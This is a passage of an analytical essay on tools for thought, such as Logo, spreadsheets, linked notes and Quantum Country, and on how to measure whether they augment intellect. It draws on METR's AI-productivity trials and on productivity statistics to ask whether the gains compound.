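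The first study was too small to settle the matter. A comparison of 16 children with 16 others can reliably detect only a very large difference, of about one standard deviation. The programmers had also been using Logo for two months before the first test, so that test was not a true baseline. The younger programmers' final plans scored higher on average than the other children's, by 70 to 47 in the first session and 86 to 67 in the second. But the gap did not widen over the four months between sessions, as it should have if Logo was causing it.

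Pea and Kurland mention a possible reason for the result. Other researchers had noticed that people often start typing a Logo program with little or no plan, because they can run it at once and fix what goes wrong. The quick feedback that made Logo inviting may have made planning unnecessary.

Pea told Education Week in 1983 that everyone assumed children picked up thinking skills "just by programming in logo". Papert replied in 1987 that asking whether Logo improves thinking was like asking whether wood makes good houses. The comparison is fair, since teachers can use Logo well or badly, but in making it Papert gave up the claim that exploration alone is enough.

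A larger body of evidence is more favorable to Papert. *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2019) pooled 105 studies with 9,139 participants and found that learning to program raised scores on other cognitive skills by an average of 0.47 standard deviations. The gains were largest in creative thinking, mathematics and metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking), and smallest in literacy and general school achievement.

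However, the result depends heavily on the comparison group. When the other pupils received no special teaching, the gain was 0.64 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 74th. When they received some alternative teaching, the gain was only 0.15, which would move the same pupil to about the 56th. Much of the apparent benefit therefore seems to come from extra teaching of any kind. Published studies also reported larger effects than unpublished reports and theses did.

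The courses lasted between 2 and 120 hours, and longer ones did not have larger effects. If early programming lessons made later learning easier, the longer courses should have had larger effects. There is therefore no sign of a compounding gain here, though the comparison can't rule one out because the studies differed in many other ways.

Matuschak and Nielsen (2019) also criticise Logo, in an essay on how to build transformative tools for thought. They knew of no professional mathematician who used Logo seriously. Nielsen, a physicist who has done research in a field close to differential geometry, doubted that it would help anyone much in learning the real subject. They argue that good tools for thought are mostly by-products of original work on serious problems, much as Engelbart wanted toolmakers to be their own first users. The criticism is slightly unfair, because a teaching tool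 can succeed without professionals using it if it prepares learners for harder work, and Scherer and colleagues did find gains in mathematics.

### The formula cell

VisiCalc, created by Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston and released in 1979, was the first spreadsheet to succeed on personal computers. Matuschak identifies its central invention as the formula cell, which holds an expression that refers to other cells. A café owner can put the price of a coffee in one cell, the number of cups sold in a second, and a formula that multiplies them to give the revenue in a third. If the owner changes the price, the spreadsheet recalculates the revenue, the profit, the tax and anything else that depends on it.

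In a spreadsheet, one formula can refer to another, so people can build a ten-year forecast from steps they understand individually. On paper, each new assumption meant recalculating every figure that depended on it, which discouraged people from trying many. Spreadsheets made it practical to test dozens of assumptions in an afternoon. Engelbart had predicted this kind of effect for his imaginary writing machine.

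Spreadsheets also let people who can't program build tools for their own work, as Engelbart intended with his CAUG-I kit. By that standard they are probably the most successful tool for thought since 1962. Their popularity mainly shows that people find them useful, but it is harder to tell how well users understand the models they build. A cell normally displays its result and hides the formula. In 2013, for example, Thomas Herndon, a graduate student in economics, examined the spreadsheet behind an influential paper on public debt and growth. He found that a formula for an average had left out five of the 20 countries. The paper's two eminent authors had missed the mistake, but Herndon could find it because the spreadsheet preserved the calculation.

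### Linked notes

Programs such as Roam Research and Obsidian let a user link any note to any other, and each note lists the notes that link to it. They are modeled on the card index of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who kept about 90,000 cross-referenced paper cards and gave them much of the credit for his dozens of books. Appleton, a designer who writes about the field, dates the excitement about such tools to around 2019, after which venture capitalists began to treat "tools for thought" as a category of software to invest in.

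The results have disappointed some of the people who know these programs best. In an interview with Muse, a company that makes an app for developing ideas, Matuschak said there didn't seem to be an effective way to accumulate daily insights into new ideas. The essayist Gwern (2024) judged in *'Tools For Thought' Failure* that the movement had "largely failed", because users put a lot of work into their notes and saved little thought.

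These are opinions rather than measurements, and Luhmann might have been just as productive without his cards. Gwern's explanation is plausible, though, because it reverses Engelbart's reasoning about the writing machine. The programs made links easy to create, but the user still had to write good notes, reread them and notice what they had in common. That work takes longer when the collection is large.

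### Quantum Country

Matuschak and Nielsen built their own tool, Quantum Country, and published figures on how well it worked. It is a free online introduction to quantum computing, a subject with many terms and symbols that are new to beginners. Its first essay takes about four hours to read and contains 112 short questions. Readers answer them as they read, then receive emails inviting them to review the questions.

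The review schedule uses spaced repetition, a technique that language learners and medical students already used. Each time a reader remembers an answer, the program waits longer before showing the question again. In the 2019 version, the gap started at five days, rose to two weeks and then a month, and reached four months after five successful reviews. If the reader forgot, the gap dropped back one level. Matuschak and Nielsen called the combination of essay and reviews a "mnemonic medium".

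"Demonstrated retention" is the longest gap between two reviews of a question after which the reader still knew the answer. Most readers who had reviewed all 112 questions six times had a total of around 6,000 days, or an average of 54 days per question, up from just over two days after the first review. The six rounds took about 95 minutes, less than a minute per question, and added about 40 per cent to the reading time.

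Matuschak and Nielsen describe this rise as exponential and write that extra effort brings "exponential returns". But the review schedule largely determines the shape of the curve, because a reader can't demonstrate 30 days' retention until the program has left a question alone for 30 days. On the 2019 schedule, even a reader who already knew the subject perfectly and never forgot anything would show retention rising from five days to two weeks, a month and eventually four months. If the program asked every question once a fortnight, the same reader's curve would be flat at 14 days. Matuschak and Nielsen acknowledge that if they had made the first gap two months and readers had still remembered, the graph would have started high and shown no exponential rise.

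The figures do show that people who kept up their reviews could remember over longer and longer gaps. To find out what the reviews contributed, Matuschak and Nielsen held back eight questions from some readers for two weeks:

| Group | Readers | Correct at first reading | Correct two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews delayed | 25 | 91% | 87% |
| Reviews as normal | 16 | 89% | 96% |

The final gap of nine percentage points has a margin of error of about six, so it is probably real. The fall from 91 to 87 per cent could easily be chance. These margins are too narrow, because they were calculated as if a reader's eight answers were independent, and someone who forgets one answer is more likely to forget another. The readers whose reviews were delayed also kept practising related questions, which probably helped them. Matuschak and Nielsen called the experiment informal and the results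 "small-but-promising".

A later experiment removed nine questions from the essay for some readers and slipped them into their reviews a month afterwards. Matuschak (2024), in *How Might We Learn?*, gave results for three groups:

| Practice on the nine questions | Result after a month |
|---|---|
| None | Most readers missed the three hardest questions, and about 15% missed the three easiest |
| While reading, with another try the next day at any they missed | Noticeably better, but many readers still missed some |
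| The same, plus one round after a week | At least 90% of readers got each question right |

The extra round took less than a minute and helped even the quarter of readers who had struggled most at first. This is good evidence that practice works, but weaker evidence about forgetting. In *Without review, most Quantum Country readers forget at least a third*, Matuschak noted that readers who had not practised the withheld questions did about as badly after five days as after a month, so many of them had probably never absorbed the details.

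In *Effects of the mnemonic medium on reader memory*, a working note last updated in 2023, Matuschak reported strong evidence that people who complete the reviews remember what they read, moderate evidence that doing so takes little effort, and "emerging" evidence that they would remember much less without the reviews. He had no evidence yet that the method works in other subjects.

Matuschak has also become more doubtful about what the scores mean. In the title of a November 2021 note, he warned that high recall may "mask forgetting because of cuing". In his 2024 talk, he described recognising the wording of a familiar question and producing the answer without really thinking. He suspected he would often remember the answer only when prompted in exactly that way, and he didn't always recognise which knowledge a real problem called for. One remedy he suggested was having AI vary the questions.

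These are problems of comprehension, and the evidence on comprehension is anecdotal. One reader expected to get lost ten minutes into a technical seminar but followed it for 40 or 45 minutes. Another, who already had a doctorate in the field, reported understanding the material much better after the reviews.

### Remembering longer and building better tools

Even a perfect result on memory would not be the kind of growth Engelbart needed. The gaps between reviews grow exponentially, but someone who can go four months instead of two without reviewing a definition still knows one definition. Matuschak said in 2024 that about ten minutes of review a day let him maintain thousands of answers and add up to 40 new ones. That is a lot for ten minutes, but adding 40 answers a day makes the collection grow linearly.

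Knowledge could compound if the facts a person already knew made new ones easier to learn. There is some reason to expect this, because experts can connect new information to what they already know. Research from the 1970s suggested that chess masters recognise between 25,000 and 100,000 patterns of pieces. Matuschak and Nielsen thought their medium might help people acquire such patterns faster, but said this needed further study. For Engelbart's bootstrapping to work, those people would also have to use what they had learned to design better tools. Learning quantum computing more quickly makes a reader better prepared to work on quantum computers, but it does not obviously help them build the next version of Quantum Country.

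### Is writing the right standard?

Matuschak and Nielsen judged in 2019 that computers had been far less transformative than older tools for thought such as language and writing. Engelbart was disappointed too. When asked in 2006 how much of his vision had come true, he answered facetiously, "about 2.8 percent".

They put much of the blame on economics. A new tool for thought is expensive to invent and cheap to copy, so the inventor gets only part of the benefit. Adobe spent heavily on its drawing program Illustrator, and smaller companies then built rivals, Sketch and Figma, without paying for the same research. Video game companies face similar copying but invest anyway, because many games earn most of their money in the first few months. A tool that takes years to master can't rely on quick sales. Patents don't help much, because competitors can usually vary an idea enough to avoid them.

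They also think the usual way of designing software is too shallow. They imagine a designer in ancient Rome whose client wants better numerals. Interviewing tax collectors might lead to slightly better Roman numerals, but it would never produce the Hindu-Arabic system. In that system, 72 + 83 and 27 + 38 both use the fact that 2 + 3 = 5, although the digits stand for units in the first sum and tens in the second. Inventing it from scratch would have taken someone who was both a great mathematician and a great designer. Few software companies employ people to do original research in the subjects their products serve, and they have little reason to start when others can copy the results.

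In a short reply that shares the essay's title, *How can we develop transformative tools for thought?*, Bernstein calls writing "the wrong standard" and proposes bookkeeping or library shelving instead. He also lists researchers the essay overlooks, including himself, and doubts that the important work happens at big companies like Adobe.

Bernstein adds that not even Engelbart claimed to match language. That is debatable, because Engelbart presented computer displays as the next stage after written symbols. But bookkeeping is a more useful comparison for tools that are only a few decades old, and the spreadsheet easily matches it. Judged this way, the record since 1962 looks much better, but it still doesn't support the compounding thesis. Bookkeeping has been enormously useful for centuries without accountants becoming better and better at inventing new kinds of it.

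### Do the results accumulate?

Matuschak and Nielsen describe the field as not yet a discipline. A few exceptional people make progress in their own ways, and newcomers can't easily learn how they do it. Yet a lot has survived from the early work:

| Earlier work | What later designers reused |
|---|---|
| APL | Operations on whole tables of numbers, in the Python library NumPy |
| Smalltalk | Overlapping windows and a style of programming built around objects |
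| Logo | Programming for children through drawing and movement, in Scratch |
| VisiCalc | The formula cell, in Excel and Google Sheets |
| SuperMemo | Growing gaps between reviews, in Anki and Quantum Country |

Much of this reuse depended on copying, which also discourages companies from investing. If Bricklin had been able to stop others from copying the formula cell, VisiCalc might have earned far more, but spreadsheets would probably have improved more slowly.

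In his 2021 essay, Matuschak considered whether the field could progress like a science and concluded that it looks more like design. Designers accumulate patterns, such as menus, copy and paste, and two-way links. These patterns make the next program quicker to build, but each new abstraction still takes ingenuity and luck, and Matuschak doubted that the process could ever be reduced to a method. In the growth model's terms, old results speed up building without making the next important idea easier to find.

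SuperMemo, the first computerised spaced-repetition system, comes closest to an exception. Its creator, Piotr Wozniak, started from nineteenth-century research on forgetting. Using the program led him to new theories of how memories fade, which he used to improve its schedule. Engelbart had hoped for this kind of feedback between a tool and its maker's understanding. Years later Matuschak drew on Wozniak's findings for his own systems. But a better schedule mostly saves review time, and Matuschak spends only about ten minutes a day on reviews.

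## How can one measure whether a tool augments intellect?

Engelbart first wanted controlled experiments, but by the time of his 1962 report he preferred to let a small team improve its own programming and trust that any real gain would be obvious. He said he changed his mind partly because he had come to better appreciate how much researchers could gain by using their own results.

Engelbart expected the group to get quicker at building a working program to a given specification, and at taking over an existing complex program, understanding it and finding its flaws.

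Working without formal experiments saved a lot of time. In a controlled experiment the tool has to stay the same while the subjects learn it and finish their tests, so the researchers would have spent months on a version they already knew how to improve. They would also have wasted effort precisely measuring early ideas that they soon dropped.

The drawback was that the group had nothing to compare itself with. If it programmed faster after a year, the cause might be the tools, a year's practice or an easier set of problems. Engelbart planned to use stricter methods only after an apparent failure, so he would never have applied them to an apparent success. In the same report he imagined a guided visit to a future laboratory, where people from fields such as sociology, biology and law have had just 15 hours of training. As evidence for the system, the guide says they are "completely and unreservedly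 unanimous in their faith" that their new abilities justify the expense. Later trials give good reason to distrust this kind of testimony.

### Four things to measure

The gains that a team notices most easily are gains in output, but an evaluator could measure at least four things:

- output, which is how much people produce with the tool, and how good it is;
- comprehension during use, which is how well they can explain the work and spot errors in it while they have the tool;
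- unaided performance, which is how well they do after the evaluator takes the tool away;
- the rate of further improvement, which is how quickly they make their own tools and methods better.

These can move in different directions. Suppose a company repairs pumps, and half of its experienced technicians get a program that names the likely fault. The others keep their manuals. All the numbers in this table are invented:

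| Measure | Both groups before | Manuals, six months later | Program, six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output: pumps repaired per week | 10 | 11 | 16 |
| Comprehension: faults explained correctly on the job, out of 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Unaided test: faults found with no program or manual, out of 20 | 14 | 15 | 11 |
| Further improvement: useful changes to the repair procedure in six months | 4 | 4 | 3 |

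With the program, the technicians repair 60 per cent more pumps, but their score without it falls from 14 to 11. Both changes could be happening because the program does the diagnosis, so the technicians get less practice at working out what is wrong with a pump.

A poor unaided score doesn't always mean that a tool has weakened someone's abilities. Someone who has always done long division on paper will also do badly without it, but we don't conclude that paper has damaged their arithmetic. Engelbart wanted to improve the person and the tools as one system, so a test without the tools can't be the only measure. The fall in the technicians' unaided scores is more worrying because they also explain fewer faults when using the program, so they would be less likely to notice when it was wrong.

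The number of changes to the procedure matters most for the bootstrapping thesis. Even the manuals group shows no compounding. It makes four changes every six months, and each saves the same amount of time, so the total time saved grows at a steady rate.

### What creativity researchers measure

Output is hard to measure when the work is creative. Cherry and Latulipe (2014) give the example of Microsoft Word in *Quantifying the Creativity Support of Digital Tools through the Creativity Support Index*. A researcher can time how long a clerk takes to produce 100 form letters with Word, but timing a short-story writer would reveal little about how well it supports the writing. Cherry and Latulipe therefore designed the Creativity Support Index (CSI), a questionnaire modelled on one that NASA uses to measure workload.

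The Creativity Support Index (CSI) covers six factors: exploration, expressiveness, enjoyment, immersion, collaboration, and whether the results were worth the effort. The user rates two statements about each factor on a scale that goes up to 10. The user then sees all 15 possible pairs of factors and chooses the one in each pair that matters more for the task, so each factor can be chosen at most five times.

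To find the score, the researcher adds a factor's two ratings, multiplies the sum by the number of wins, totals the six products and divides by 3. The largest possible total is 20 × 15 = 300, so the score is out of 100. Here are invented answers from a songwriter who has tried a composing program:

| Factor | Ratings | Sum | Wins | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 8, 9 | 17 | 5 | 85 |
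| Expressiveness | 7, 8 | 15 | 4 | 60 |
| Results worth effort | 8, 7 | 15 | 3 | 45 |
| Enjoyment | 9, 9 | 18 | 2 | 36 |
| Immersion | 6, 5 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Collaboration | 2, 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 81 | 15 | 237 |

The score is 237/3 = 79. Without the weights, the ratings would total 81 out of 120, or 67.5 per cent. The weighted score is higher because this songwriter works alone and doesn't care that the program is bad for collaboration.

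The CSI takes less than five minutes and is a sensible way to compare how two tools feel to similar people doing the same task. But a score of 79 doesn't measure whether the song is any good, or whether the songwriter has learned anything about harmony. A program that wrote most of the song might score higher. Cherry and Latulipe intended researchers to use the CSI alongside other measures.

*Beyond Productivity* (Cox, Djernæs and van Berkel, 2025) reviewed 173 evaluations of creativity tools from 2015 to 2024. The user's experience was measured in 155 of them and the quality of the work in 93. Only 26 looked for any benefit to the user beyond the work, and 13 of those, about 8 per cent of the total, measured lasting abilities. Fifty studies used all or part of the Creativity Support Index, while 84 wrote at least some of their own usability questions, which makes their results hard to compare.

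None of the categories in the review covers whether users went on to improve their tools. Cox and colleagues left out purely observational studies and surveys of how people use existing products, so they may have missed some evidence about long-term use. Still, researchers in this field rarely check whether users learn anything, so they are unlikely to have detected compounding.

Neighbouring fields don't offer a ready-made measure either. The Augmented Humans conference series traces its roots partly to Engelbart, but Villa and El Ali (2026), in *15 Years of Augmented Human(s) Research*, found that its main topics were touch feedback, wearable sensors, eye tracking, bodily interaction and sport. They warn that vague definitions have made it unclear how the field should measure progress. At a 2025 workshop on AI and tools for thought, 56 researchers and designers discussed which measures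 could show how AI changes people's thinking. Summarising the workshop in *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI*, Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues (2025) list the effects of prolonged AI use on critical thinking among the open questions.

### Why people misjudge their own gains

Asking users whether a tool helps is easy, but they can be badly wrong even about their own speed. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, showed this in a randomised trial in early 2025. For the trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

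The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. Before the assignment, the programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After the trial, they estimated how much AI had helped.

| Source of the figure | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
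| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by the programmers | 24% less |
| The programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The measured slowdown is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent, but even the low end is far from what the programmers believed. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the real times at about 0.6, so they could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how AI affected those times.

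Screen recordings showed that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working this way took less effort, which may have made it feel faster. METR (2025) later wrote that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust lesson than the slowdown.

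The slowdown finding is now out of date. Even at the time, Becker and colleagues expected AI to help more with new projects and unfamiliar code, and the tools have improved greatly since. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent for the original programmers and by 4 per cent for the new ones. The interval around each estimate includes a slowdown of up to 9 per cent.

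These figures probably understate the gain, because people had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they held back some tasks that might be randomly assigned to be done without it. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, so those tenfold speed-ups never entered the data. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to report how long each task took. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis of the original trial, doubts that anyone will ever repeat such measurements.

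In *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*, METR (2026) also tried to get better self-reports by asking 349 technical workers about the value of their work as well as their speed. The median answer for speed was that AI made them three times as fast, while the medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

Both answers could be honest. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on the usual work, at the usual speed, and ten on charts that would have taken 90 hours without AI. All of this would once have taken 120 hours, so the speed-up is threefold. But if the charts are worth no more than ten hours of the usual work, the researcher has created no extra value. Some of the largest claims also look exaggerated. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions.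 METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

A more recent design avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which everyone used AI but was randomly assigned either an older or a newer model. They all had eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a good way to compare two tools on output, but eight hours is far too short to see whether people use a better tool to make the next one.

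### A trial that could detect compounding

Measuring a rate of improvement is difficult even with a company's cooperation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimates of the acceleration at the AI company Anthropic ran from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. A trial could do better by comparing teams that use their own improvements with similar teams that don't. It might involve 24 teams of five programmers and last three years:

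1. All the teams start with the same tools. In each three-month round, every team builds a better programming kit, which includes software, methods and training.
2. Chance assigns 12 teams to the loop group, which uses its latest kit to build the next one. The 12 comparison teams hand over each finished kit and go back to the tools they started with.
3. After each round, outside programmers try the kits on new tasks of similar difficulty, without knowing which group made them. The evaluators time the work and check that the programs run.
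4. Every six months, the team members explain an unfamiliar program and look for planted errors in it, first with their tools and then without them.

Both groups would get the same practice at building kits, so a difference between the kits should come from the loop. Both would also receive new commercial AI models on the same day. Otherwise the comparison teams would probably quit, as METR's experience suggests, and the tools in the trial would soon be obsolete.

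Suppose that outside programmers start at a speed of 100. The comparison kits add 10 points in every round, while the loop kits add 10 per cent:

| Length of trial | Comparison group | Loop group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (4 rounds) | 140 | 146 | 5% |
| 2 years (8 rounds) | 180 | 214 | 19% |
| 3 years (12 rounds) | 220 | 314 | 43% |

Suppose chance differences between teams have a standard deviation of about 30 per cent. By a standard calculation, a study would then need about 12 teams per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap after three years, 50 after two years and 700 after one.

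Proving compounding would require both a gap and yearly gains that keep growing, because one very good tool could create a gap by raising the loop teams' pace just once. In this example, their gains are 46 points in the first year, 68 in the second and 99 in the third.

The testing would be fairly cheap. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, which proposes timing engineers on fixed tasks whenever a new AI model comes out, estimates that 50 hours of testing would cost around $10,000. At that rate, 20 hours for each of the trial's 288 kits would cost about $1.2 million. Wages would cost much more. Paying 120 programmers $150,000 a year each for three years would cost $54 million, which is still less than a fifth of what the Gates Foundation spent on its school networks. The uplift proposal also stresses swapping the engineers around, which this trial would need to do because people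 are faster at a task they have solved before.

The comparison teams would be hard to isolate completely. They would learn from designing their own kits and might start using the same methods without the software, which would narrow the gap. The trial would also miss a weak loop. If the loop kits improved by 2 per cent a round and the comparison kits by 2 percentage points, the gap after three years would be only about 2 per cent. At that pace the loop teams would take 35 rounds, or nearly nine years, to double the speed of the programmers using their kits.

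## What do productivity statistics say about compounding gains?

Nobody has run a trial like this, but businesses have spent heavily on computers since the 1960s, which amounts to an uncontrolled version of one. If better tools kept making people better at improving their tools and methods, output per hour of work, known as labour productivity, should have grown faster and faster. US figures for labour productivity go back to 1947.

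### Solow's remark

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow, who won the Nobel Prize that year for his work on growth, wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists use the term "productivity paradox" for this pattern of heavy investment in computers with little rise in measured productivity.

Triplett (1998) reported in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* that American labour productivity grew by 2.9 per cent a year from 1948 to 1973 and by 1.1 per cent a year after that. Output per hour doubles in about 24 years at the first rate and 63 years at the second. Growth in multifactor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital together, slowed from 1.9 per cent a year to 0.2 per cent. Meanwhile, computers' share of real business investment in equipment rose from almost nothing in 1975 to more than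 27 per cent by 1996, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology.

The slowdown began before most offices had a computer, so computers can't have started it. The economist Zvi Griliches called it a problem, "but not a computer problem", and wondered what was happening to science and inventiveness. Still, two decades of buying computers did not visibly reverse the slowdown, which is awkward for Engelbart's thesis.

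Part of the answer is that computers were a smaller part of the economy than they seemed. Economists estimate their contribution with growth accounting, which divides growth among its sources:

output growth = s₁·g₁ + s₂·g₂ + s₃·g₃ + m

The three inputs are computers, other capital and labour. Each s is an input's share of total costs and each g is its growth rate. The last term, m, is multifactor productivity growth, which covers whatever the inputs don't explain. If computers make up 1 per cent of costs and their quantity grows by 20 per cent a year, they add 0.2 percentage points to growth.

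Two teams of economists found about the same contribution from computers in the 1980s. When one team assumed that computers earned unusually high returns, the contribution rose only to 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points. Computers made up about 2 per cent or less of the capital stock, partly because firms replace them so quickly.

The same arithmetic shows how a tool can improve enormously without transforming the economy. As the price of computing fell more than two-thousandfold in about 45 years, people began using computers for work that had not been worth the cost before, so each extra use tended to be less valuable than the last. As a graduate student, Triplett took his punched cards to a computer centre and waited to use the machine, but by 1998 he had a computer on his desk that sat idle until he needed it. He noted that a faster computer barely speeds up the typing of a letter, because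 the typist is usually the bottleneck.

### Gains that the statistics miss

Some economists thought the gains were real but missing from the statistics. Banks and insurers used computers heavily, and a bank's output is hard to define, let alone measure. Triplett gives the example of an American toy company that uses computers and cheap telecommunications to reorganise itself. It designs its toys in the United States, hires Asian factories to make them, has them shipped directly to American shops and handles the billing offshore. Profits rise, but only a head office remains in the country, and statisticians have no good measure of its output.

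Productivity statistics also leave out some of the benefit of more user-friendly software. If icons help people finish more work, the gain appears in output, but the statistics don't count the benefit if icons only make the day more pleasant.

Triplett accepted that errors like these probably hid some of the computer's contribution, but doubted that they were large enough to explain the paradox. The timing is also a difficulty, because the shift towards services that are hard to measure was gradual, whereas productivity slowed abruptly.

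### Electric motors and the J-curve

The best-known argument for patience about productivity gains from computers comes from the economic historian Paul David, who compared computers with electric motors in 1990. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts along the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. When owners first adopted electricity, many replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. The bigger gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines to suit the flow of work. David found no effect on manufacturing productivity growth before the early 1920s, four decades after the first central power station opened. It took manufacturers until then to electrify slightly more than half of their mechanical power.

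This supports Engelbart's view that tools and methods have to change together. But Triplett doubted the comparison, because the price of electricity never fell nearly as fast as the price of computing. The owner of a mill beside a stream had no reason to replace the water wheel quickly, so electricity spread at first through new factories in new places. Computers became cheap so fast that they soon displaced mechanical calculators and punched-card sorters. The objection weakens David's timetable more than his main point, since a firm can replace its calculators in a year but take much longer to reorganise its work.

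*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains how this reorganisation distorts the statistics. Suppose a warehouse has 100 workers, who each ship 100 parcels a day:

1. The warehouse buys a new stock-tracking system. For a year, ten workers stop shipping parcels and instead redesign procedures, clean up data and train their colleagues. The other 90 ship 9,000 parcels a day.
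2. Statisticians count 100 workers and 9,000 parcels, so measured productivity falls from 100 to 90. The new procedures are an investment, much like a new building, but nobody records them as output. If the statisticians valued them at the 1,000 parcels a day that the warehouse gave up, productivity would have stayed at 100.
3. The ten workers go back to shipping, and the new procedures let everyone ship 110 parcels a day. Measured productivity jumps from 90 to 110, a rise of 22 per cent, although the real gain is 10 per cent.
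4. Productivity stays at 110 until the warehouse finds something else to improve.

Measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly tracing a letter J on a graph. "The Productivity J-Curve" estimated that, after correcting for the uncounted investment that went with computers and software, American multifactor productivity was 15.9 per cent higher at the end of 2017 than the official figures showed. The difference is substantial, but it built up over decades. Spread over 30 years, for example, it would add about half a percentage point a year.

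The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss a technology when productivity dips at first. When productivity later climbs, a one-time gain can look like the start of an acceleration, so the rise needs careful interpretation too.

### The boom of 1995 to 2004

Productivity did pick up eventually. In a 2008 study of the recovery, Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh used growth accounting to estimate how much information technology (IT) had contributed. The figures are percentage points a year:

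| | 1973–1995 | 1995–2000 | 2000–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 1.49 | 2.70 | 2.50 |
| From more IT equipment and software per hour worked | 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.58 |
| From greater efficiency in making IT | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| From everything else | 0.84 | 1.11 | 1.54 |

Growth before 1995 is higher here than in Triplett's figures because the study used later data and a broader measure. Growth rose by 1.21 points after 1995, and the two IT rows account for 0.94 points of that rise, more than three-quarters. Solow's remark was out of date within about a decade.

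However, IT's contribution to productivity growth fell after 2000. Part of that contribution comes from more efficient production of IT, including the gains from engineers using computers to design better chips. If those gains had been compounding across the whole economy, their contribution should have kept rising. Productivity growth held up because other sources contributed more, which may be the delayed benefit of reorganisation that David's comparison predicts. Some of the growth may also have come from firms cutting jobs after the investment boom collapsed.

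Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued in 2000, at the height of the boom, that computers did not measure up to the great inventions of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, such as electric light, the internal combustion engine and indoor plumbing. He also found that multifactor productivity had improved only among manufacturers of durable goods, including computers, and not in the other 88 per cent of the economy. Later research by John Fernald and Shanthi Ramnath found gains in industries that used the technology as well, so Gordon was too pessimistic. But he was right that the boom might not last. Productivity growth had slowed again by about 2005, three years before the worst of the financial crisis.

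Some of the money also went on projects that produced nothing. Triplett cites a 1998 newspaper report that companies abandoned 42 per cent of their IT projects before completion. People who did get new systems lost time unlearning the old commands, and few organisations recorded what that time cost.

### A higher level or faster growth?

A technology that raises an economy's productivity only once still takes years to spread, and growth is faster throughout that time. Suppose output per hour starts at 100 and would grow by 1.5 per cent a year without new technology. The table compares this baseline with three hypothetical technologies. The first raises productivity by 15 per cent over ten years and then has no further effect. The second adds 15 per cent every decade. The third adds 15 per cent in the first decade, 30 per cent in the second and 60 per cent in the third.

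| | Growth a year, years 1–10 | Years 11–20 | Years 21–30 | Level after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new technology | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 156 |
| One-time gain | 2.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 180 |
| Lasting faster growth | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 238 |
| Accelerating growth | 2.9% | 4.2% | 6.4% | 374 |

All three technologies look the same in the figures for the first ten years, so an economist in 2004 could not have told which kind computers were.

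Evidence from the next 15 years was much clearer, and it fits a one-time gain far better than lasting or accelerating growth. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, by the economist Frey (2026), puts productivity growth at roughly 3 per cent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s. From 2007 to 2019 it averaged 1.5 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The boom left output per hour perhaps 15 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, which is very valuable, but growth then returned to about its pre-boom rate.

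Other factors might have offset a continuing gain from computers. The financial crisis, for example, reduced investment, and growth might have been even slower without better software. But an accelerating gain would have become harder to offset as the years passed.

In a weaker sense, productivity has compounded all along. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts average growth since 1947 at 2.2 per cent a year, and steady percentage growth is exponential. Output per hour is now about five and a half times its 1947 level. However, growth was faster in the 25 years before 1973, when few people used computers, than it has been since. Businesses and governments also employed many more researchers and engineers over time, so the tools alone can't explain why growth continued.

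One explanation that Triplett reviews is that economists were counting innovations on an arithmetic scale when they should have used a logarithmic one, which may help explain why people expected more from computers. Suppose an economy with 1,000 products gains 50 new ones in a year, an increase of 5 per cent. An economy with 10,000 products needs 500 new ones to match that rate. If it gains only 200, shoppers see four times as many new products, but the rate of improvement has fallen to 2 per cent.

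### AI and the figures up to late 2026

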